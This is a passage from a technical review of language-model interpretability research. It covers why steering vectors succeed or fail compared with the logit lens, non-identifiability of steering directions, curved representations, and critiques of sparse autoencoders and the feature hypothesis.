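Nadaf set out to explain why steering fails. The results did not fit the prediction that steering fails when the logit lens cannot find the answer in a model's intermediate states. That prediction rests on the possibility that the information is missing from those states.

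The vectors in the study are function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a particular task. For each task, Nadaf took 15 prompts with five worked examples before the question, and the same 15 questions without examples. The vector is the average last-token state with examples minus the average without. Adding it to the model's state on a new question should make the model behave as if the examples were in the prompt.

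Each task had eight templates, ranging from "The capital of France is" to "capital(France) =". Testing each template's vector on questions in the other seven gives 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total. Among tasks where steering worked at all, changing the template lowered average accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. The cosine between two templates' vectors barely helped predict how well they transferred, explaining at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance after accounting for the task.

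Nadaf then applied the logit lens to the same questions, without examples or steering. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, the study counts:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Steering and the logit lens usually succeeded together, but when only one worked, it was mostly steering. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens's ten most likely tokens included the right answer for at most 5.6% of questions at any layer.

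The methods also worked at different depths. In the four tasks that Nadaf plots layer by layer, which are the clearest examples, vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. Averaged over all tasks, the best layer for steering was about 11 of 32 in Llama, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma. Where Nadaf could measure both, answers typically became readable 12 layers after the best layer for steering.

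One vector has to work for 90 countries, so it cannot contain the name of any particular capital. When Nadaf decoded the vectors with the lens, the top tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks with more than 90% accuracy. The vector seems to specify which operation to carry out, and the later layers then apply it to the country in the question. Neither the vector nor the state it is added to has to be in the output layer's format for this to work.

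### How far the counts can be trusted

The table's results depend on a low threshold. Steering succeeds if average accuracy exceeds 10%, and the lens succeeds if the right first token is among the top ten for more than 10% of questions at the best layer. Steering also benefits because Nadaf tried every layer with eight strengths from 0.5 to 5, refined the strength around the best value and reported the best result. The study does not describe a separate prompt set for choosing these settings.

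Searching over many layers and strengths can produce a high score by chance. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of answering each question correctly at every setting, and an experimenter tries 32 layers with eight strengths each on 50 questions. If the 256 results were independent, the best accuracy would be 20% or more about three times in four. Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the bias is smaller than this. The bias cannot explain an accuracy of 88%, but it matters for results near the threshold.

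The steering figures behind the table also appear to come from each task's best template. For capitals in Llama, 88% is the best template's accuracy, while the average over all eight templates is 66.5%. Nadaf's stated criterion is the average. Using the published averages and the same lens figures, there are 9 cases where steering works without a readable answer and 8 where the answer is readable but steering fails, instead of 10 and 3. Seven of those 8 come from spelling words backwards and reversing the sentiment of a phrase, two tasks on which steering rarely worked in any model. The study therefore still shows clear cases of steering without a readable answer, but it is weak evidence that the reverse is rare.

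Elsewhere, Nadaf counts 14 cases of steering without readability instead of 10. The four extra cases, one each in base Gemma, instruction-tuned Gemma, base Llama and instruction-tuned Mistral, most likely come from the sentiment task. A correct answer in that task can begin with almost any token, so for the count of 10 the lens only had to show whether a state leaned towards positive or negative words. For the count of 14, Nadaf seems to use the first token for this task as well, which makes the lens fail more often.

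Scoring may also account for part of the gap between steering and the lens. A steered answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five, but a lens reading counts only if it gives the word's first token as the next token. For capitals in Llama, the lens found the right token in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer, even after steering. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction. If the readings after steering include that layer, as those without steering do, the model must usually have written something else before the capital, or the readings must have been checked for the wrong form of the token. When the task was to name a word's first letter, Nadaf checked for the bare letter, but a model continuing a sentence would normally produce a different token that includes the preceding space.

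In Mistral, steering often made the answer readable. In the instruction-tuned model, the lens's success rate for the colours of objects rose from 1% to 92%. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral add information about the answer to the stream, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process it. Even in Mistral the effect varies by task, since steering left capitals almost as unreadable as before.

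Nadaf also tried stronger decoders. A restricted tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each entry of the state but not mix entries, made only 1 of the 14 cases readable. The restriction makes this failure weaker evidence, not stronger as Nadaf claims, because a weak decoder can miss information that a stronger one would find. A trained two-layer network found the information in 5 of the 10 cases. To rule out guessing from common answers, Nadaf also trained the same network on shuffled answers and required the one trained on the correct answers to do clearly better.

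Three of the five cases that remained unreadable concern the colours of objects. The task has only about eight possible colours, so a network can include nearly all of them in its ten guesses without using any information about the object. The version with shuffled answers scored 88–99%, so the version with real answers had little room to do better. We therefore can't tell from these three cases whether the state contained the colour.

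### Where the logit lens predicts success

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the logit lens is a good guide to where steering works. This seems to contradict Nadaf because Billa's vectors have a different purpose, which is to produce a particular answer. To steer towards "Paris", one averages the states from prompts whose answer is "Paris", subtracts the average from other prompts, and measures how much adding the resulting vector raises the probability of "Paris".

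Billa compared 24 families of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, in five models. Billa measured the share of prompts for which the logit lens's top token was correct at the best layer. This share had a rank correlation of between 0.86 and 0.91 with the largest steering effect. The lens also helped to choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a vector added at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13.

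The proposed reason is that few layers remain close to the output to transform the added vector, so its effect roughly adds to that of the original activation. If the vector decodes as "Paris", adding it makes "Paris" more likely. A general linear probe is a less reliable guide to whether steering will work. Billa's probes separated the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in early layers had no effect.

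Several results limit how widely the rule applies. Families in which the lens finds nothing usually can't be steered either, and including them raises the correlation. Among families with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Billa had first compared five more varied families and found no significant correlation between concepts (0.18). The strong correlation appeared only with families that had matching formats and equal numbers of examples. Gender was one exception to the rule, because the lens identified it correctly half the time but steering raised the probability of "she" by only about 1 percentage point, from about 40%.

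Billa concludes that difference-of-means steering fails in layers where a concept is present but the lens cannot decode it. Nadaf's function vectors are also differences of means, yet they work in such layers. Billa's conclusion seems to hold for vectors that represent an answer but not for those that represent an operation. Zahedi and colleagues had similarly found that, in Gemma-3-4B, which lens gave the better direction depended on whether the aim was to replace the country in a question or to produce an answer directly.

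Strength may also explain part of the difference. Billa describes adding the difference of means unscaled, while Nadaf multiplied it by up to 5. A layer that seems unresponsive at one strength may respond at a higher one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that steering vectors usually work best about halfway through a model. But the right layer for a given vector depends on what the vector is supposed to change and how much processing that change still needs.

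### Many vectors for one behaviour

If very different vectors can produce the same behaviour, success with one of them is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) call this problem the non-identifiability of steering vectors.

The toy model shows how two quite different vectors can have the same effect. Adding (4, −2) to the state (1, 7) gives "hot" a probability of 80%. Adding (−0.41, −5) also gives 80%, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.37 and the second slightly lowers the first entry, which stands for "hot" at the output. The second vector makes the new state, (0.59, 2), much shorter than the old one, so normalisation enlarges what remains of the first entry, and the neuron produces the rest of the effect. An experimenter who saw only the output could not tell which vector was closer to the model's own representation of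 heat.

In real models, many different vectors can have the same effect. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported in 2024 more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. In GPT-2-XL, adding only the first 1,120 of a wedding vector's 1,600 entries produced more talk of weddings than adding all of them. Braun made vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and on largely the same behaviours.

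Steering may therefore work simply because many combinations of direction, layer and strength produce a given behaviour in a large network, so a search will usually find one. Successful steering would then be little evidence of how the model represents anything.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested part of this idea. They gave models prompts with mismatched examples, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, and used function vectors to restore the correct task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate into Spanish. They chose the task, layer and strength using separate data and tested the vectors on 64 new prompts per model.

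If a vector recreates the state that the model normally reaches when it performs the task, then copying that state from a prompt with correct examples should also work. Adding a vector should work even if its length is at most the natural distance between the original state and the copied one. Shih and colleagues compared both interventions with a reference intervention, which replaced the last token's state with its state from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the reference effect.

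| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Vector at the length of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Vector at the strength chosen by the search | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Other directions, as long as the chosen vector | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. We can't expect a forecast based on small changes to hold at those lengths. In Qwen, three other directions taken from the data did slightly better than the intended vector, and only a random one did much worse. The deflationary explanation fits Qwen fairly well, because the search found a strength at which several different directions produced the wanted answer. It fits Llama less well, because none of the other directions worked nearly as well as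 the intended vector.

Shih and colleagues also subtracted each vector at a layer after the one where they had added it. Subtracting it soon after adding it removed the effect, so the vector had not quickly started a process that could continue without it. But the study covers one selected setting in each model and intervenes only at the last token. The model may normally represent the task across several tokens or layers, and copying one state would then fail even if that state were part of the representation.

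Adding a vector can also change a value that the model goes on to use. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then flipped one part of that state inside the model by adding a vector restricted to at most 16 dimensions, leaving the written text unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the next answer followed from the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equally restricted changes in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the vector was not just pushing the model towards a fixed answer.

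A function vector for the 80% version produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. The two methods look similar if we compare only their outputs, but only 6–13% of the function vector's squared length lay within the 16 dimensions that stored the state. A correct output therefore does not show that a vector has changed the quantity it was meant to represent.

### What different vectors have in common

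Cheng and colleagues studied what happens inside a model after adding different vectors that make it more or less likely to refuse requests. They built the vectors in three ways: from differences of means, by training on example answers, and by training on preferences between answers. Vectors added at the same layer had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another.

Cheng and colleagues then searched for the connections between components that carried the effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. They could also set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the different methods partly agreed on which entries mattered.

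This weakens the strongest form of the deflationary explanation, that the vectors work through unrelated accidents in the network. The vectors shared a small effective part and a common route to the output, though they differed in many entries that had little effect. Non-identifiability here means that an experimenter cannot identify the effective part from a single vector, but comparing several may help.

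The same experiments help to explain why adding a vector can work despite the nonlinear layers. When Cheng and colleagues fixed every attention weight at its value from the unsteered run, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three families of models. The vectors mostly changed the information that heads passed on, and their effect depended little on changes in which tokens the heads attended to. An attention block with fixed weights is linear, apart from normalisation, so the computation of attention weights, one of the model's main nonlinearities, contributed little to this kind of steering. The MLP blocks remained nonlinear and carried part of the effect. This evidence concerns a single behaviour, and steering that changes which facts a model retrieves might rely more on attention weights.

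### When a quantity lies on a curve

Steering with a single vector moves every state along a straight line. This can be enough to get from one group of states to another, such as from polite to rude, but it can fail for a quantity with many values if the states for those values lie on a curve.

Sarfati and colleagues studied such a case in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After several hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one approximated a normal distribution with the right mean and spread. They then varied the mean with the spread fixed, and averaged the model's states for each mean. At layer 15 of 16, these averages formed a curve. Varying the spread instead gave another curve, roughly at right angles to the first.

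Adding part of the vector from the average state for a low mean to the average state for a high mean shifted the model's predicted mean, but it also increased the spread of its predictions. Moving the state through the average states for the means in between changed the predicted mean and kept the spread nearly constant. An independent reproduction confirmed both results.

To see where the extra spread comes from, suppose a model stores a mean m and a spread s in the state (m, m² + s), and later layers recover the spread by subtracting the square of the first entry from the second. With a spread of 1, the state for m = −1 is (−1, 2) and the state for m = 1 is (1, 2).

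| Mean | State on the straight line | Spread recovered | State on the curve | Spread recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | 1 | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 2) | 1.75 | (−0.5, 1.25) | 1 |
| 0 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 2) | −0.25 | (1.5, 3.25) | 1 |

The straight line is correct at both ends, so a test of only these two values would miss the error. Halfway along, the recovered spread has doubled, and beyond the end it becomes negative, which is meaningless. The best strength also depends on the starting point. For example, if adding a vector moves the state for −1 exactly to the state for 1, adding the same vector to the state for 0 gives (2, 1), which is far from the curve.

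A linear probe would not reveal the problem, because the first entry in the example gives the mean perfectly in every state. But changing that entry alone also changes the spread. To keep the spread constant, an experimenter has to change the second entry too, by an amount that depends on the current mean. Sarfati and colleagues likewise distinguish the directions that best predict the mean from the path the states follow as the mean changes.

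Curved steering also has limits. Adding the path for the mean to the path for the spread predicted the model's states well near the starting point but poorly when both quantities changed a lot, so the two changes cannot always simply be added. Following a curve also requires examples of the values in between, which are easy to generate for lists of numbers but harder to obtain for a trait such as honesty. Researchers have used SAEs to find circular features, such as the days of the week, which suggests that curves are not confined to number tasks. It is not known how many of the behaviours in Braun's 36 datasets lie on curves, but low agreement among the training differences could be a sign of curves.

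## Sparse autoencoders: what a good reconstruction shows

An SAE with enough dictionary vectors can reconstruct even states that lie on a curve. A good reconstruction may therefore mean only that sums of a few dictionary vectors come close to the model's states. Researchers usually also hope that each vector stands for something a person can recognise and that the model uses the same vectors in its own computation, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

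### Twelve vectors on a circle

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ grows by 15 degrees per hour. An SAE with twelve vectors, spaced evenly around the circle, can approximate any time with one active vector. Each vector covers two hours, and no state is more than 15 degrees from the nearest one. If the SAE scales the nearest vector optimally, it explains 97.7% of the variance of the states. The vectors also have clear meanings; for example, one is active only from 4 to 6 p.m. and another only just before dawn.

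Later layers need not use any of the twelve dictionary vectors. A layer can compute the time six hours from now by turning (x, y) into (−y, x), a quarter turn that is the same linear map for every time of day. Rotating the whole dictionary by ten degrees would shift the two-hour windows slightly but give equally good reconstructions, so reconstruction quality is no reason to prefer either dictionary. An intervention could also wrongly suggest that the model uses these particular vectors. Replacing the late-afternoon vector with the noon vector would make the model answer as if it were noon, because both vectors lie in the plane the model uses.

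### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see how much of a state matters to the model, researchers replace it with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Many papers convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

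L_ablated is the loss after ablation, which here means replacing the state with zeros. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 after ablation. The SAE then recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or about 91%, of the loss added by ablation. But the loss is still 50% higher than the original model's, and the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

The percentage is high because the baseline is poor. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, which is better than 13. If the researchers instead replaced the state with an average state and got a loss of 7, the same SAE would recover only 80%. A reader therefore can't judge from the percentage alone how much damage the SAE does.

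The rise in loss is more informative. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) reports it alongside the reconstruction error for SAEs trained on all layers of a model at once. The last column below converts the rise into the typical probability of the correct token, as a share of its original value.

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Rise in loss | Probability of correct token |
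|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.3% | 0.759 | 47% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.5% | 0.404 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.0% | 1.483 | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 0.347 | 71% |

The SAE for Llama leaves the most variance unexplained but does the least damage. Later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to others, so the size of a reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict its effect.

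When OpenAI researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) give reasons to doubt that a larger dictionary would be enough to fix SAEs' reconstruction errors. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map from the original states predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A similar fit predicted 70–95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The errors are therefore not random noise, and the researchers conclude that SAEs largely fail to learn some sizeable subspaces.

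In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. A new SAE trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly, and its features were harder to interpret. This part still raised the loss in proportion to its size, so the model uses what is missing. Choosing better activations for the existing dictionary reduced this error only slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. If this trend continues, the sparse sum will miss some of what the model uses, however large the dictionary becomes.

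### Interpretable features in random networks

Large SAEs have too many features for people to check by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description. Another uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new texts. Accurate predictions show that the description fits the feature's activity, but they don't show that the network under study learned the feature.

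Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability as those of the trained originals. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. In a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

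A random network can produce such features because words are already sparse. If only one token in a million is "serendipitous", that token leaves a distinctive trace even after passing through random layers, and a feature that detects it is easy to describe. To look for more abstract features, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but remained low in random ones, so the SAE features did differ in a way that the interpretability scores had not shown.

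According to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers considered the result valid but attributed it partly to the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. They originally titled the paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", but the version published in 2026 has the narrower title about metrics.

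### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. It first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial states, each with 100 entries and each the sum of about 20 vectors from a known set of 3,200. When some vectors appeared much more often than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true vectors, almost all frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each state, recovered 43%. When all vectors were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The training objective can therefore lead an SAE to the true vectors, but a good reconstruction does not show that the SAE has found them.

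They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with either the decoder or the encoder vectors fixed at random values. In a milder version, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The causal-editing test checks whether swapping feature activations can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

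| | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU design) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal-editing score (BatchTopK design) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but in this table only the milder version does. That version can still learn a great deal despite its restriction. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas a random vector in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional state space typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction.

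The fully random versions are a stricter control. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, though much better than one might expect. On a test of detecting a concept from a single feature, a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With more than 70,000 features available, one may match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe the study as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

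Small differences in scores on these tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. Chanin audited the standard collection of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found that two should not be used. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and were worse at distinguishing between SAEs, than researchers had assumed.

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, repeating the training should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Longer training may increase this overlap. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a small transformer trained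 on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but dictionaries from different seeds kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000. Training only until the reconstruction is good may therefore be too short to produce a reproducible dictionary.

### SAE probes against simple probes

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained simple probes on Gemma-2-9B's state at the last token, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

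The SAE computes its features from the state, so they can't contain information the state lacks. They could only make the relevant information easier to find, and the researchers expected this to help most when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled. For few or unbalanced examples, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes did not improve the average result. For mislabelled examples, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better. Overall, SAE probes beat the simple methods on 2.2% of the datasets.

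An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined features from all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, but the simple probes they were compared with used only the last token. When the simple probes also used information from all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

In one of the failures, a feature's label was too broad. The feature was labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at distinguishing English texts that mention them from those that don't, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature, which seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, was more successful. Its output conflicted with some of the labels in a well-known dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic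 regression also revealed the labelling problem, but the single feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their work one data point, not a wholesale critique. They add that even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly. So the results weaken the practical case for SAE probes more than they weaken the claim that models have sparse features.

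### Features that respond and features that act

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether the model uses it. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that changing a feature can strongly affect what the model writes, but a feature that responds to a concept does not always make the model write about that concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder vector and keep the 20 most likely tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

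output score = P_after − P_before, with P = (1 − r / |V|) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. High input scores were common in early layers of Gemma 2 and high output scores in late ones, but few features had both.

A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. The model did use this feature, as information about the preceding text. A low output score therefore means only that a feature is unsuitable for promoting certain words.

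Removing features with low output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, which is consistent with using the benchmark's originally published SAE scores as the baseline. The improvement over their own unfiltered features was smaller. The strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both layers. The filtered averages leave out concepts whose features the filter removed, so they are not directly comparable with scores for the whole benchmark.

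Later studies also find that selection matters, but they differ on how to select. *Steering LLMs?* labelled features by matching their activity to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way steered nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompts. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. The study chose each feature's strength on some answers and scored it on others, so the result doesn't come from picking the best of many noisy scores. This suggests that a well-matched label can predict a feature's effect even when the feature wasn't selected for that effect.

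Other studies found a weaker link. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable they are and how well they steer. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE therefore steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to work about equally well, which may mean that the SAE has split one concept into several features.

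These interventions are good evidence that some dictionary vectors point in directions the model responds to. They don't test the dictionary as a whole, especially when the experimenter clamps a feature and leaves the reconstruction error in place, because the model then still receives everything the SAE did not reconstruct.

### Circles for days and months

If an SAE splits one concept into several features, the model may be using the whole group. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) looks for groups that form a single multidimensional feature.

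In their definition, a feature assigns a vector to every input on which it is active, such as a point in a plane to each mention of a weekday. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in at least one of these ways:

- The two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
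- The feature is a mixture of separate cases, and in one of them b is always zero. An example is a set of dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis and only one appears at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or shows it to be a mixture. On a full circle, the coordinates are not independent, because y must be 0 when x = 1 but must be 1 or −1 when x = 0, and rotating the circle does not change this dependence. The circle is not a mixture either, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

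Real features meet such definitions only approximately, so the researchers measured how closely they fit. For weekdays in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared 0.95 bits of information even after the rotation that made them most independent. At most 47.5% of the points lay close to any one line, a smaller share than in typical groups of SAE features.

The SAEs represented each circle with a group of dictionary vectors. Two vectors could span the circle's plane, but most points would then need both. The sparsity penalty is lower when many vectors are spread over the plane and each point uses only the nearest, as in the time-of-day example. Neighbouring vectors then have high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped the dictionary by cosine similarity and rebuilt the states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.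 Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups.

To test whether models compute with the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can contain a suitable representation without being able to use it for a task.

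To intervene, they fitted a linear map from the state at the weekday's token to a point on a circle. Then they moved that point to another day and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the model reads the day from a position on the circle.

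In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in the plane that the SAE found also put the new answer ahead of the old one, by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task. In layer 6, the same SAE plane still put the new answer ahead by 2.32 logits, while the same fitted plane only brought the two answers about level. In this case, the SAE led to a plane that the model uses, not to any single dictionary vector. It remains unclear how common such features are, since the researchers found few others that they could interpret.

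### Sums of planes and states that are not sums

A circle does not make a state non-additive. If each feature has its own small subspace, the state is still a sum:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ is a short list of coordinates, such as a point on the weekday circle, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into the residual stream. An experimenter can change Monday to Thursday by adding V(f_Thursday − f_Monday), which leaves the other terms unchanged. This vector depends on the starting day, so no single vector changes every day to Thursday. The researchers call the circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

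A representation is not additive if the contribution of one property depends on another. The table shows two ways to store a colour and a shape.

| Object | Additive | Not additive |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the additive version, changing blue to red always adds (1, 0). In the non-additive version, it adds (1, 0) for a square and (−1, 0) for a circle, so no single direction represents red. An SAE could still reconstruct every state in the non-additive version perfectly, using one easily interpreted vector each for "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle". A small reconstruction error therefore does not rule out non-additive representations. We can test for them by comparing the effect of the same change in different contexts.

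### The strong feature hypothesis

"The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong", a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, questions the hypothesis that a network consists entirely of features. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction with one meaning, and a complete list of the features and their connections would explain what the network does. Engels and colleagues summarise Smith's view as saying that there is evidence only for a weak form, in which some features are linear. Successful probes, steering vectors and SAE features show that some directions are meaningful, but they cannot show that the network contains nothing else.

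Smith also argues that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without representing that rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". No part of the program represented this rule, and the habit resulted from how its parts worked together. A language model may have such habits too. An SAE couldn't find a feature for one, however large its dictionary, because the habit would lie in the model's weights and not in any state.

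Another difficulty is that even if every concept has a direction, the same state can be split into concepts in more than one way. Suppose a model represents animals by size and furriness, and a bear is (1, 1). One later neuron responds only when both entries are high and retrieves facts about bears. Another depends only on the second entry and retrieves facts about allergies. The state equals one "bear" vector, but it also equals a "size" vector plus a "fur" vector. Including all three at full strength would give (2, 2), twice the state.

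"Bear" can be described as a combination of attributes such as size and fur, but whether the dictionary lists attributes or animals, it simplifies one part of the computation and complicates the other. With 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, a dictionary of attributes would connect each animal's facts to dozens of attributes, while a dictionary of animals would connect the allergy neuron to every furry animal. An SAE is trained only on the states, so it can't identify which variables each part of the network reads. Finding those requires studying the later layers' weights or intervening on what they receive.

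## The explanation from next-token training and gradient descent

Trained models often represent concepts as directions, although neither the residual stream nor the linear output layer forces them to. Training may favour models that do this. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Yibo Jiang and colleagues, is the main attempt to prove it. The paper derives linear directions from the probabilities a well-trained model has learned and, separately, from gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's weights in whatever way reduces its error fastest.

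### Contexts and tokens as lists of concepts

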